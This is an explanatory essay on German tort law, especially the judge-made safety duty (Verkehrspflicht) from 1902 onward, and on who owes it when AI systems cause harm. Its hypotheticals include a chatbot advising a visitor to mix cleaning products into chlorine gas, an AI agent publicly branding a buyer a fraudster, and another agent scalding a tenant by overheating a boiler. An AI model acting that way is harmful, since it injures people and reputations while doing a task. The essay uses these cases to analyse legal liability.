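# Court-made safety duties for AI deployers: what German tort law suggests

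## The parts of German tort law the subject rests on

German tort law (Deliktsrecht) governs compensation between people even when they have no contract with each other, such as a pedestrian and the driver who hits her. Its main rules are in §§ 823 to 853 of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), in force since 1900. These general rules, which the legislature wrote with dangers such as straying animals and collapsing buildings in mind, also apply to a business that hurts someone by using an AI system. The sections are short, and judges have worked out much of what they require in practice. The most important judge-made addition for AI is the safety duty (Verkehrspflicht), which dates back to 1902 and requires anyone who creates or controls a source of danger to take reasonable precautions to protect others.

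### Deployer, provider, affected person

Suppose a chain of hardware shops puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its goods. A software company built the chatbot and sells it under its own name. A visitor asks whether two cleaning products can be mixed, the chatbot answers yes, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas that damages the visitor's lungs.

The software company is the provider because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The shop chain is the deployer (Betreiber) because it uses the system in its own business. The visitor is an affected person, and so is a child in the next room who breathes the gas without having typed a question. A chain that built its own chatbot would be both provider and deployer.

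Contracts often assign liability in advance, but in principle they bind only the people who made them, and tort law protects everyone else. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, on the law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, reports that the Grok Bot of the AI company xAI has been able to make telephone calls for users in the United States since 4 November 2026, and that xAI's terms make the user the "caller of record", solely responsible for the call. In Germany, such a clause could settle who is liable as between xAI and its user, but it could not take away a tort claim from the person who answers the phone.

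### § 823(1), element by element

Under § 823(1), people must pay compensation if they intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injure someone else's life, limb, health, freedom or property, "or some other right" (official translation, Federal Ministry of Justice). Lawyers check each element in turn, and a claim under this provision fails if any is missing.

Rüfner (2014), in *Introduction to German Law*, uses a road accident to show the steps of a tort claim. T is driving too fast, fails to see V crossing the road, and runs V over. V, a self-employed lawyer, cannot work for six weeks and sues for €8,000 in lost profits and €10,000 for suffering.

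- Protected interest. V's body and health are on the list. "Some other right" is narrower than it sounds: it takes in only rights that hold against everybody, as property does, so a claim under a contract falls outside. The courts have, however, recognised two further rights that matter a good deal for AI. One is the general right of personality, which includes a person's reputation. The other is the right to one's business.
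- Infringement. Something the defendant did must have injured that interest. T drove into V.
- Causation. V would have been unhurt had T driven properly. That test alone reaches too far. Someone coughs loudly on a suburban train, a startled neighbour treads on a third passenger's foot, and that passenger, who has a rare vein disease, ends up in hospital. The example comes from a lecture script, Universität Greifswald's *Delikts- und Schadensrecht* (2016). Courts therefore disregard consequences that lie outside all ordinary expectation, and they ask whether the rule serves to prevent this kind of harm at all.
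- Unlawfulness. When someone directly injures another's body or property, courts infer unlawfulness from the injury itself, unless the defendant has a justification such as self-defence or consent. For the personality and business rights they first weigh the interests of both sides.
- Fault. This means intention or negligence, and negligence means falling short of the care that the situation objectively requires. T cannot plead inexperience. The injured person normally has to prove fault, which the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), expects to be a frequent problem for people whom an AI system has harmed.
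- Damage. The injury must in turn have caused a loss. T then has to put V in the position V would have been in without the accident, which covers treatment costs and lost profits, and V can also claim money for pain.

### Harm by inaction and harm at a distance

In Rüfner's second case, the accident instead happens because the brakes of T's car have a design defect. E, an employee of the manufacturer, designed them. T may have done nothing wrong, and E and the manufacturer never came near V. E and the manufacturer did help cause the accident, but every carmaker contributes in this way to the accidents its cars are involved in, and that alone does not make selling cars unlawful. When harm results from later events or other people's choices, a court cannot infer unlawfulness from the injury alone and needs a further test to decide which of those who contributed are responsible.

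Failure to act raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a house owner leaves ice on the pavement and a passer-by falls. In purely causal terms, the owner's inaction is no different from that of everyone else in town who could have cleared the ice. A court can hold the owner liable only if it first finds that the owner, and not the neighbours, had a duty to clear it.

Liability for indirect harm and liability for failing to act both depend on a duty, but § 823(1) does not specify who has one or what it requires. The safety duty fills this gap, and someone who breaches it acts unlawfully in either case.

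The hardware chain's case has both features. The injury to the visitor's lungs was indirect, because the visitor mixed the products, relying on a sentence that no employee wrote. The claim against the chain will also be about omissions, such as failing to test the chatbot on obvious questions or failing to take it offline after the first complaints. A claimant's lawyer could correctly answer that putting the chatbot on the website was a positive act, but the harm remains indirect, and the court still has to decide what precautions the chain owed. Nearly every dispute about an AI deployer's negligence will come down to that question.

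### Money lost without an injury

The Civil Code's drafters rejected the French rule of the time, under which anyone who culpably causes damage must make it good, because it would have left too much to judges. They chose three narrower grounds of liability: injury to a listed interest (§ 823(1)), breach of a statute that protects the victim (§ 823(2)), and intentional harm that offends common decency (§ 826). The main gap they left is financial loss caused by mere negligence, which § 823(1) does not cover unless a listed interest of the victim has also been injured.

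In an example from the Greifswald script, a footballer breaks his leg because of someone's carelessness. He recovers his treatment costs and lost win bonuses. His club loses matches, spectators and advertising income while he is out, but it recovers nothing, even though its loss may be much larger. The player recovers because his loss follows from an injury to his body. The club has only a contract with him, which does not count as an "other right".

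The law treats false information the same way. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim of a car dealer who had lost business because a general market report gave wrong prices for the Goggomobil, a small car. The report had not referred to any particular dealer, and the judges thought economic reporting would become unduly risky if an inaccurate statement created liability to everyone who indirectly lost money because of it. In Rüfner's third case, modelled on a famous English one, a bank's letter describes a company as creditworthy shortly before the company becomes insolvent. A business that relied on the letter is left with more than €17,000 in bad debts, but neither its property nor any other listed interest has been injured.

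This matters for AI because so much of what deployers use it for consists of giving information. Take the hardware chain's chatbot again, with three different mistakes:

- The answer about cleaning products injures the visitor's health. § 823(1) applies, although the chatbot produced nothing except text.
- The chatbot's answer is that a public subsidy covers a certain heat pump. It does not, and a visitor who bought the pump from another shop is several thousand euros short. In tort the visitor has no claim for negligence.
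- The chatbot's answer is that a local plumber is insolvent, and the plumber loses orders. The loss is again only money, but this time the false statement concerns the plumber, whose personality or business right it may infringe. § 824 adds a separate claim against anyone who spreads untrue facts that endanger another's credit and who ought to have known better.

Someone an AI system describes wrongly often has a stronger claim in tort than someone who believes its output. In February 2024 the Landgericht Kiel, a regional court, held a platform liable for false and commercially damaging information that its own AI software produced.

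Contract law closes part of the gap. A party who breaks a contract owes compensation even for purely financial loss, a contrast with tort law described in the Universität des Saarlandes' *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht*. The courts have extended contractual liability to some outsiders because tort law is so narrow here. A customer who bought the heat pump from the chain may well have a claim, but a stranger who only read the chatbot's answer will find it much harder to establish one.

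### Protective statutes, helpers and injunctions

Under § 823(2), a person who breaches a statute intended to protect others owes them damages if they were at fault. The statute can cover financial loss if preventing that loss is one of its purposes. The claimant must also belong to the group the statute protects. The criminal offence of negligent bodily harm, for example, protects an injured footballer but not his club. Parliament can exclude such claims, as it did in the Supply Chain Act, which imposes due-diligence duties on companies. Under § 3(3) of that Act, a breach of those duties does not give rise to civil liability, but any liability that exists independently of the Act remains, as *A. Legislation* sets out. Liability for breaching a safety duty is independent in this sense.

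Under § 831, whoever gives another person a task is liable for damage that person unlawfully causes while carrying it out. The employer avoids liability by proving that they took proper care in choosing the helper and in any duty they had to supply equipment or direct the work. They can also avoid it by proving that the damage would have happened even with such care. This burden of proof helps the victim, but a firm with decent hiring and supervision records can often meet it. An AI system is not a legal person, so a chatbot does not count as "another person" under § 831, but an employee who switches off its safety filter does.

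§ 1004 entitles an owner to demand that someone who interferes with their property remove the interference, and to seek an injunction if further interference is likely. The courts apply it by analogy to the other interests that tort law protects, including reputation. The claim does not require fault. German lawyers call the defendant the interferer (Störer) and distinguish the direct interferer, whose own act causes the wrong, from the indirect interferer, who only contributes to someone else's wrong.

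If the plumber sues for damages, he must prove that the chain was negligent and that he lost orders because of the chatbot. To get an injunction, he need only show that the statement infringes his rights and is likely to be repeated, which courts usually presume after the first time. The injunction doesn't compensate him for the lost orders, but it forbids the chain to let the statement appear again, on pain of a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A court may impose the fine only if the chain is to blame for the repetition. When a chatbot keeps producing the same falsehood about someone, an injunction is often the more useful remedy and nearly always the easier one to win. Because the court doesn't have to find negligence to grant one, the judgment gives less guidance on how much care a deployer must take.

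### Strict liability

Some German statutes make people liable without fault because they run something dangerous. Course material from the Universität des Saarlandes lists the keeper of a car, the operator of a nuclear plant and the manufacturer of a defective product. Germany has no strict liability for AI as such. In 2022 the Deutscher Juristentag, a national congress of lawyers, called for strict liability, modelled on the car keeper's, for autonomous systems of comparable danger. *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, 2023), by a working group of the state justice ministers, advised against any such extension. No statute sets out the civil liability of deployers either. The EU's AI Act creates no claims for damages, and the reformed Product Liability Act applies chiefly to manufacturers, though *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports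 that it extends to software and AI systems from 9 December 2026.

### The courts and the weight of their decisions

Small civil claims start in a local court (Amtsgericht) and most others in a regional court (Landgericht). The losing party can appeal a Landgericht judgment to a higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht), which can review the facts as well as the law. The next appeal is to the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), which considers only points of law and, as a rule, only cases that raise a question of general importance or on which courts have diverged. Its Sixth Civil Senate handles most tort cases. Docket numbers show which level of court heard a case. "VI ZR" marks an appeal on points of law before that senate, "U" an appeal in an Oberlandesgericht, and "O" a first-instance case in a Landgericht, such as the Kiel judgment, 6 O 151/23.

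Precedents do not formally bind German judges as they do English ones. A Landgericht may depart from a BGH judgment if its judges think it wrong. The BGH's legal view binds a lower court only when the BGH sends a case back to it, and only in that case. (Decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court do bind all courts.) In practice lower courts mostly follow the BGH, because the losing party would otherwise appeal, and lawyers advise their clients accordingly. A settled line of BGH judgments is therefore about as reliable as a statute. Other judges are free to reject the reasoning of a single Landgericht judgment, and may not even mention it.

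## How German courts created the duty, from 1902 to the present formula

When the Civil Code came into force on 1 January 1900, it was unclear whether § 823(1) made people liable for failing to act. The provision covers someone who "injures" another, and the idea of fault that German lawyers had inherited did not fit inaction well. Jansen (2012) explains in *Law of Torts/Delict, General and Lex Aquilia* that fault had come in the early nineteenth century to mean moral blame for committing an act that the law prohibited. A landowner who lets a tree rot commits no such act. The Code contained a few special rules for people who fail to keep something under control, including parents, keepers of animals and holders of buildings, but no general rule. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court until 1945, developed one over about twenty years.

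### The rotten tree, 1902

An old, rotten tree on a public road fell and damaged the property next to it. The Prussian state was responsible for maintaining the tree, and the neighbour sued the state treasury. The Oberlandesgericht Marienwerder dismissed the claim on appeal because, in its view, the new Code imposed no liability for omissions. *Die Verkehrssicherungspflicht* (Braun 2015), a lecture by a lawyer at a municipal liability insurer, describes the case as the Reichsgericht's first opportunity to decide whether that view was correct.

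The closest written rule was § 836. It makes anyone who holds land as their own liable if a building or other structure attached to the land collapses or sheds parts because of bad construction or poor maintenance, and this hurts someone or damages their property. The holder is not liable if they prove that they took the care needed to avert the danger. The neighbour could not use § 836 itself, because a tree is not built and so is not a structure.

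The Reichsgericht read § 836 as one instance of a wider principle, that people must stop their things from harming others. It could instead have treated the section as an exception, reasoning that the drafters had made holders of buildings liable and said nothing about trees, so the owner of a tree was not liable. On the court's reading, only the rule on proof was special to § 836. The principle covered everything under a person's control, and a breach could support a claim under § 823(1). In the judgment (RGZ 52, 373) the court wrote that everyone should "now" answer for damage done by their things, so far as "fair consideration" for the other person's interests would have required them to prevent it. The "now" marks a break with the law before 1900.

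The Code's wording did not require that conclusion, and the lower court's reading was defensible. The better argument for the Reichsgericht's view is consistency, since a neighbour's roof is just as damaged whether a chimney or a tree falls on it, and the owner can inspect either. Later scholars have reversed the relationship between § 836 and the general safety duty. Petershagen (2000), in *Die Gebäudehaftung*, a book on liability for buildings, classes § 836 as a special case of the general duty, although the judges had taken the principle behind that duty from § 836.

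Courts drew the general principle from § 836 but did not carry over its rule on proof. The holder of a building has to show that they were careful if its chimney falls, while a person injured by a falling tree starts with the ordinary burden of proving fault. Petershagen discusses the old question of whether courts should extend the presumption of fault to other things, in his case trees and lifts. For now, a person who sues the deployer of an AI system also starts with the burden of proving fault.

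### The icy steps, 1903

A few months later the Reichsgericht heard the case of a man who had fallen at night on a public stairway that was slippery with snow and in bad repair (RGZ 54, 53). According to Joos's thesis on the duties of private landowners, *Die Verkehrssicherungspflicht auf privaten Grundstücken*, the court held that anyone who opens land to public traffic is liable for harm that results from poor maintenance or from failing to remove dangers.

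The result resembles that of the tree case, but the reason for the duty has shifted from owning the thing to letting people use it. Whoever is in charge of a stairway is liable because they let people use it, and those people rely on its being passable. This reason also covers dangers that the person in charge did nothing to cause, such as snow. Because the court applied private law to a public way, a public body could not avoid the duty by arguing that maintaining roads was a public task.

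A Bundestag paper on road safety describes the duty to keep roads safe as a sub-case of the general safety duty under §§ 823 ff., but in most federal states an injured road user now sues under the rules on official liability (§ 839). The authority's duties to road users are much the same under both sets of rules.

### The vet and the butcher, 1921

Both early cases concerned a place or an object, but the anthrax case (RGZ 102, 372) did not. A vet attended a diseased farm animal that then had to be slaughtered, and the butcher who slaughtered it caught anthrax. The vet had not warned him of the danger of infection or made sure that he protected himself. The butcher had no contract on which to sue, because the vet's client was the animal's owner. The vet did not own the animal or the place where it was slaughtered.

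The Reichsgericht nevertheless held that the vet owed the butcher a duty in tort. The judges reasoned that people who practise an occupation or run a business offering services to the public take on responsibility for the orderly conduct of those services, and that this responsibility extends to people other than the client. The case against the vet was strong because he was the person on the spot who could recognise anthrax, and he could have warned the butcher in a few words.

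Of the three decisions, this one matters most for AI. A chatbot or a program that sorts job applications is hard to compare with a staircase, but a business that uses one is, like the vet, carrying on an activity for other people. The business will often be better placed than those people to know where the system goes wrong.

The German terms changed with the cases. *Verkehr* means both road traffic and dealings between people in general. The older term, *Verkehrssicherungspflicht*, suits duties to keep paths and stairs safe. Joos treats it as one variety of the wider *Verkehrspflicht*, which also covers the professional duties of doctors, the handling of fireworks and the disposal of oily waste. He notes that lawyers often use the two words interchangeably.

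### The present formula

The BGH, which became the highest civil court in 1950, has repeated the rule so often that its wording hardly varies. In paraphrase, anyone who creates a danger, or lets one continue in their area of responsibility, must take the necessary and reasonable precautions to protect others from it. Joos quotes a version from the early 1990s that applies to "everyone" and is not confined to land, buildings or any particular trade. Because the duty covers only reasonable precautions, nobody has to rule out every conceivable accident.

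A judgment of 6 March 2014 (III ZR 352/13), which Braun recounts, applies the formula to trees, the subject with which it began. In June 2011 a man left his car in a public car park beside a row of poplars fifty to sixty years old. A branch with green leaves broke off and damaged the car, and he sued the town. The Landgericht Meiningen dismissed the claim. The Oberlandesgericht in Thuringia allowed it in principle but reduced it by one third because the man lived nearby and must have known that branches came down. Poplars shed even healthy branches more often than most trees do, and in that court's view the town should have closed the parking spaces if it could not fell the trees at once, or at least put up a clear warning sign.

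The BGH dismissed the entire claim. The town had inspected the poplars properly in the summer of 2010 and again the following winter, and both the tree and the branch had been healthy. The judges held that a branch breaking naturally and without warning is one of the risks of life, even where the species is prone to it. Otherwise towns would have to fell, fence off or signpost every poplar near a road. The 2014 decision followed the same principle as the 1902 one, in which a rotten tree had exposed its owner to liability, but this time there was no sign of danger for the owner to notice.

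A second decision, of 14 February 2017 (VI ZR 254/16), again concerned ice. According to UV Recht & Reha Aktuell (2017), a bulletin of the statutory accident insurers, an employer had sued to recover sick pay, and the BGH set aside a judgment of the Landgericht Köln. A duty to clear and grit streets and paths arises only when they are generally slippery, and isolated icy patches are not enough. The BGH added that a municipal street-cleaning by-law, properly interpreted, cannot require more of residents than the general safety duty under § 823(1), a judge-made duty that appears in no statute.

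The formula's wording has changed less than how strictly judges apply it. According to Braun, the Reichsgericht demanded rather little and seldom found a breach, the BGH grew stricter from the 1950s at the latest, and in the ten to twenty years before 2015 the courts moved back towards expecting people to look after themselves. Braun's employer insures the municipalities that pay such claims, and he plainly welcomes this last change, but he describes it with some caution. His source for it is a doctoral thesis about the rotten tree and its consequences.

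### Where the duty belongs in the Code

The Reichsgericht placed the duty in § 823(1), and the courts have left it there. Scholars have disputed this placement since at least the 1970s. Part of the dispute is only about tidy classification, but the rest affects who can recover damages.

Some writers hold that safety duties are protective statutes within § 823(2), or so similar that courts should treat them the same way. The best known is Christian von Bar, whose 1980 book on safety duties Joos cites throughout. The Introductory Act to the Civil Code defines a statute as any legal rule, written or not, and von Bar regards the safety duties as customary law, so they would count as statutes even though judges created them. Other writers base the duties on §§ 831 ff., because these sections already lay down safety duties for particular fields. The Reichsgericht argued similarly in 1902.

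Most scholars side with the courts. Joos reports several of their reasons, including that subsection 2 exists to bring outside rules into tort law, whereas safety duties are tort law's own rules of conduct, and that moving them there would make the exception larger than the rule. In *Schutzgesetze*, an essay first published in 1983, Canaris (2012) gave the weightiest reason for keeping them in § 823(1), which is that the Code's drafters deliberately left financial harm caused by carelessness uncompensated, and judges must not undo that decision by another route.

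If the safety duty belongs to § 823(1), a visitor who bought a heat pump because the hardware chain's chatbot gave a wrong answer about a subsidy cannot recover the loss in tort, however badly the chain tested the system. Under § 823(2), the visitor could argue that the duty to test the chatbot was meant to protect the money of people who relied on its answers. That argument would not always succeed, and von Bar himself accepted duties to protect other people's money only within limits, chiefly for professionals on whose information others depend. But every such case would then depend on what the judges took the duty's purpose to be, and since judges also create the duty, little besides their own restraint would limit liability. Opponents call such liability boundless ("uferlos").

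The legislature is aware of the same risk. When it passed the Supply Chain Act, the official materials stated that the Act's due-diligence duties were not protective norms under § 823(2). According to *A. Legislation*, parliament later added the clause ruling out civil liability because the first draft had not addressed the question, which had raised doubts.

§ 823(1) and § 823(2) also treat fault differently. Under § 823(2) the defendant need only have been careless in breaching the rule, not in causing the injury that followed. If the chain negligently skipped its tests, it could not defend itself by saying that nobody would have expected chlorine gas. Courts also generally presume fault once a claimant has proved the breach of a sufficiently specific protective statute, while under § 823(1) the claimant has to prove it. In practice the difference is smaller than this suggests. A claimant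 who proves that the defendant omitted a precaution a careful person would have taken has usually proved most of the carelessness as well, and foreseeability already helps determine whether the duty required that precaution.

The classification therefore matters a great deal for financial loss and much less for fault. The courts' position on financial loss has held for more than a century, and a deployer can rely on it with some confidence. But the arguments for § 823(2) remain, and claimants may find them more attractive as businesses use machines to give more of their advice.

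### From trees to marketplaces

Like the Reichsgericht, other European courts had to adapt an old law of wrongs to accidents. Jansen counts the extension of liability to omissions and indirect harm among the main changes in European tort law during the twentieth century. In decisions of 1896 and 1930, French judges used a few words of their code to create strict liability for damage caused by things, and the House of Lords recognised a general liability for negligence in 1932. German judges kept the requirement of fault and concentrated on defining duties, though Joos remarks that liability for breach of a safety duty sometimes comes very close to liability without fault.

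The duty spread in a fairly regular way. A case begins with an injury for which the Code has no rule. The judges compare the danger with one the law already covers, such as a collapsing building, and ask whether any difference between them should matter. If none does, they state the duty broadly enough to cover both. Later judgments work out what the duty requires for different kinds of danger, and the commentaries sort these judgments into groups such as building sites, garden ponds, stairs, icicles and snow sliding off roofs.

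The courts also applied the duty to manufacturers. The Reichsgericht had already discussed their duty to recall defective goods. In the fowl pest case of 1968, the BGH allowed a farmer to claim in tort against the maker of a contaminated vaccine, although he had no contract with the maker. It also required the maker to disprove fault. By 2007 the idea had spread beyond § 823. In an unfair competition case that year, the BGH held that once the online marketplace eBay knew that sellers were offering media harmful to young people, it had to act against those offers and take reasonable steps to prevent similar ones.

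In most disputes the groups of cases matter more than the formula, because they contain the practical answers. For trees, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm requires a visual check from the ground twice a year, while courts in Cologne and Aachen accept intervals that vary with the tree, as professional guidelines recommend. For winter paths, the test is general slipperiness. Courts can still correct these answers. Most lower courts had assumed that towns must always grit zebra crossings, and Braun admits to having published the same mistaken view. In July 2015 the BGH held that the duty covers only busy and indispensable crossings, and that a zebra crossing is not automatically one of them.

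A court deciding a case about the hardware chain's chatbot therefore does not need to invent a duty. The chain opened the chatbot to the public, as someone once opened the steps, and it runs the chatbot as part of a business, as the vet ran his practice. The commentaries have a settled view that trees should be checked twice a year, but none on how often or how thoroughly a business has to check what its chatbot tells people.

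## Who owes the duty: opening, controlling or taking over a source of danger

The safety duty applies to "everyone", but German courts impose it on a particular defendant only if that defendant created the danger or opened it to others, controls the thing or area the danger comes from, or took over the job of guarding against it. These grounds often overlap, and several people can owe a duty over the same danger. That matters for AI because the business using a system, the company that built it and the contractor maintaining it are often separate firms.

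### Ice, a container door and a winter service

In the case of the icy steps, the Reichsgericht based the duty on the opening of a source of danger, and courts still use this ground. In April 2021, a father taking his son to nursery slipped on an uncleared strip beside the road and broke his ankle. The Oberlandesgericht (OLG) Bamberg, in *Verkehrssicherungspflicht gegenüber einem auf glatter Straße ausgerutschten Fußgänger* (2025), based the duty to clear and grit a path on the path being open to traffic. A by-law required owners of adjoining land to keep such strips clear, and the town owned the land next to this one. The judges expected particular care at the hours when parents bring and collect their children, because the town knew that more people walked there then.

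Someone who opens a source of danger can remain responsible after parting with the thing that causes it. The vaccine maker in the fowl pest case no longer had the contaminated vaccine when it caused the damage.

The court in the rotten tree case of 1902 based the duty on control, and the same reasoning applies to movable things. In a case from Krefeld, a gust of wind slammed the door of a transport container and injured the haulier in charge of loading it. The haulier sued the container's owner. In *Haftung des Eigentümers eines Transportcontainers aus Verkehrssicherungspflichtverletzung* (2013), the BGH considered the owner's safety duty and dismissed the haulier's appeal. Ownership is a reason to examine the owner's conduct, but the owner may still have done enough to meet the duty.

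Defendants often deny both that they opened a source of danger and that they controlled it. In an appeal published in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2020), a landowner argued that it had not opened the way to the public and did not physically control the land. The regional court (Landgericht) had ordered the landowner and a second defendant to pay €11,000 for a badly broken leg.

The leading example of taking over a source of danger is a BGH judgment of 22 January 2008 (VI ZR 126/07), which UV Recht & Reha Aktuell reprints. On 5 February 2001 a tenant in Berlin fell on ice as she left her building. The city had passed the duty to clear snow to building owners, and this building's owner had left the work to a winter-service contractor for more than ten years. A Berlin statute required a notice to the authorities when an owner passed the duty on, but nobody had sent one for that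 winter. The Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, therefore held that the contractor was not responsible for the spot where she fell.

The BGH set that judgment aside. It held that the contractor owes the duty if he actually takes over the job and the owner takes no precautions because he relies on the contractor. The duty exists even if their contract is void. Because the duty is the contractor's own, its content depends on what people at that spot need for their safety, whatever the two firms agreed.

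A promise alone is therefore not enough. According to *Fortgeschrittenenklausur* (2019), a model answer to a law exam, house rules that oblige a tenant to shovel snow do not show that the tenant has taken over the duty. A person can also take on a duty partway through a project. The accident insurers' association DGUV (2007) reports a higher regional court's view that an architect owes outsiders no general safety duty, but must protect them from harm connected with the building work after taking over site management.

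### What stays behind after delegation

According to the Berlin judgment, a person who hands a duty to a contractor by clear and unambiguous agreement keeps only a duty to check and supervise the contractor. That person must also have chosen a suitable contractor.

In the Bavarian case, the town had tried to delegate its safety duties to the Bavarian Red Cross, which ran the nursery and had accepted them in its contract with the town. Red Cross staff cleared only the entrance and never the strip along the road, which the town's workers dealt with when they cleared the road. Nobody had complained to the town. OLG Bamberg accepted that a person who delegates may generally trust the contractor until there is a concrete reason for doubt. But it held that the town could not rely on the absence of complaints and should have checked regularly, and often enough, whether the Red Cross was doing the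 work. Because the town had not done so, it was again responsible for the strip, alongside the Red Cross.

Those two statements are hard to reconcile, since people who simply trust someone do not check on them regularly. The facts soften the conflict, because the town's own workers were clearing a strip that the Red Cross was supposed to clear and could therefore see the reason for doubt.

Delegation helps a defendant much less against someone with whom it has a contract. The BGH's judgment of 6 August 2025 (VIII ZR 250/23) concerned a landlord who had hired a firm to clear snow. According to the summary in Haufe's *Der Verwalterbrief* (2025), a newsletter for property managers, only the general duty in tort narrows to supervision. The duty under the lease is unchanged, and the landlord is liable for the firm's carelessness as if it were his own. This follows from § 278 of the Civil Code,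 which applies where a legal relationship such as a contract already exists and, unlike § 831, does not let the defendant avoid liability by proving careful selection. Selle (2025), in *Rechtsprechungsübersicht im Zivilrecht*, explains that the landlord's contractual duty comes from the lease and does not depend on owning a source of danger.

Suppose the hardware chain hires an agency to run its chatbot and check the answers. If the agency actually does this work and the chain relies on it, the visitor who breathed the chlorine gas can sue the agency in tort, even if the agency's contract with the chain is invalid. The chain must still check from time to time that the agency does the work, even if it receives no complaints. If the visitor bought the cleaning products from the chain and the chatbot's advice was part of that sale, the chain may also be liable for the agency's carelessness under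 § 278.

The chain might instead buy a second AI system to check the first one's answers. On the BGH's reasoning, the chain would then keep the whole duty, because whoever takes over a safety duty becomes liable for it and software cannot be liable. Part of the duty would pass to the company behind the checking system only if that company took on the monitoring as a service.

### Is an AI system a source of danger?

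A source of danger is a thing, place or activity that can injure others unless someone takes precautions. The law professor Herbert Zech, who prepared the expert opinion on autonomous systems for the Deutscher Juristentag, described in 2020 what might bring digital systems under that heading. Zech, in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, singles out three technical developments:

- Learning. A system that learns changes its behaviour in response to data, so its programmers need not think through every state it can reach, and they have less influence on what it does. It may do things nobody expected.
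- Robotics. Older software gave information to people, who then decided what to do. A system connected to sensors and motors can injure someone without a human act in between.
- Networking. A self-driving car that calculates its route from other vehicles' data can crash because that data was wrong. Connections also give attackers a way in.

Zech describes opacity as a gap in knowledge. People still know little about how learning systems reach their results, and that knowledge is spread unevenly among developers, deployers, the state and those affected.

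Autonomy needs a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Oster's *Haftung für Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzungen durch Künstliche Intelligenz*, a paper based on a 2018 lecture, calls a decision autonomous if even the programmer could not have foreseen it. A pocket calculator is not autonomous, however complicated the sum, because it takes in nothing new after someone presses the equals key. The chess computer Deep Blue was autonomous in Oster's sense because its programmers could not predict its moves. It did not learn, though, and they had to correct its mistakes between games, whereas the Go program AlphaGo improved through machine learning. Autonomy is also a matter of degree. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, refers to operation with varying levels of autonomy.

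One objection is that most software with these features is harmless in most of its uses. Oster's examples of learning systems include Amazon's product recommendations, which presumably injure very few people. He warns against deriving legal answers from AI in general, since a self-driving car that breaks a leg and a chatbot that damages a reputation raise different problems. Zech does not treat all AI as dangerous either. The strict liability he suggests for the medium term would cover only certain clearly defined systems.

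The objection is right about AI as a class, but the safety duty has never depended on whether a whole class of things is dangerous. Most stairs are harmless, and a poplar is a source of danger only on some days and for some people. The hardware chain's chatbot endangers nobody while it recommends paint colours, but it becomes dangerous when a customer asks about mixing chemicals. A court can therefore ask what the system does where the deployer has put it. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, points out that fault liability is neutral between technologies and has applied to both horse-drawn coaches and steam engines. On that view, a court can apply § 823(1) to AI without first deciding whether AI is something new.

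A defendant may still argue that the harm belongs to the ordinary risks of life, as the BGH held when a healthy poplar branch fell on a parked car. Zech rejects this argument for new technologies. People can be left to bear a risk if they know about it and can avoid it, but with a new technology often neither is true. The poplar case fits this distinction, since the driver could see the trees, whereas a patient may never learn that software sorted her scan. Zech's argument is weaker for a person who knows that she is talking to a machine and could easily check what it tells her.

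### Four deployers

Suppose a clinic buys a tool that marks suspicious areas on lung scans. The provider chose the training data and can change the tool through updates. The clinic controls which patients' scans go through the tool, whether its scanners produce the kind of image the tool was made for, and whether a radiologist also looks at the scans the tool passes as clear. The clinic has opened a source of danger to its patients and controls the setting in which the tool is used, so it owes them a safety duty. The provider is responsible for flaws in the model that no sensible check at the clinic would have revealed.

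The older law on equipment supports that division. *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Hacker, 2018) gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that has always worked and then explodes during a cleaning job, destroying a vase. The cleaning company must have chosen the machine carefully and maintained it, but it need not keep searching for hidden defects. If the company took that care, the owner of the vase has to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

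Zech observes that with learning systems, influence passes from the programmers to whoever does the training, and that a deployer who trains the system controls more of the risk than a deployer of ordinary software. For example, a farm supplier might download an open model, which its developer has published for anyone to copy, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the supplier's own records to advise farmers on mixing pesticides. The supplier chooses the records and can test the result and take the system offline, while the original developer can do none of this to a copy on someone else's server.

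The supplier therefore bears the main responsibility, and it is both provider and deployer if it offers the adviser under its own name. But it has no influence over what the model learned before the download. According to Zech, developing a technology does not normally make anyone liable, although he can imagine cases in which merely distributing an especially dangerous one would breach a duty.

Suppose a private person lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps on its own, sell her old furniture online. A buyer withdraws, and the agent posts under her name that he is a known fraudster. She started the agent, chose its task, gave it access to her account and can switch it off, which is enough for her to have both opened and controlled a source of danger. The AI Act does not treat people as deployers when they use a system for purely personal purposes, but the safety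 duty has no such exception and also applies, for example, to a private house owner with an icy path.

She knows less about the agent than the provider, which may have seen how it reacts to failed sales across thousands of accounts, while she has seen only one. Zech distinguishes professional operators, who have special knowledge of the risks, from those who have none, and he regards better technical knowledge as stronger control over the risk. Her duty will amount to little more than setting sensible limits for the agent and reacting when she notices something wrong.

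It is hardest to tell who controls a danger when AI systems deal with each other. Suppose a property manager's agent receives a complaint about lukewarm water and passes it to the agent of a heating contractor, which has remote access to the boiler. The contractor's agent sets the temperature far too high, and the water scalds a tenant. The manager controls what its agent may pass on, and to whom. The contractor controls access to the boiler and could have set an upper limit on the temperature. Each firm's AI provider controls the model its agent runs on.

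Even if no human at either firm agreed to anything, the lack of a valid contract would not protect the contractor under the BGH's 2008 judgment, because responsibility in tort follows from actually taking over the work while the other side relies on it. A contractor that connects its agent to customers' boilers so that the agent can handle such requests has arguably taken over the work. However, the court was not considering AI agents, and the contractor could reply that only a person's reliance counts.

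The tenant will also have trouble finding out whether the fault lay in the request or in the response. Zech expects this difficulty to grow as systems become more networked. The machine that did the damage and the firm running it are usually easy to identify, but whoever supplied the faulty data may never be found. If only the firm running the machine pays damages, the others have less reason to take care.

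### Manufacturer or deployer?

Deployers' control in these cases is the subject of a long-running argument over who should pay when AI causes harm. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for those who operate high-risk AI systems. The European Commission did not adopt this approach, and its own 2022 proposals concentrated on manufacturers. Wagner welcomed the Commission's choice without reservation.

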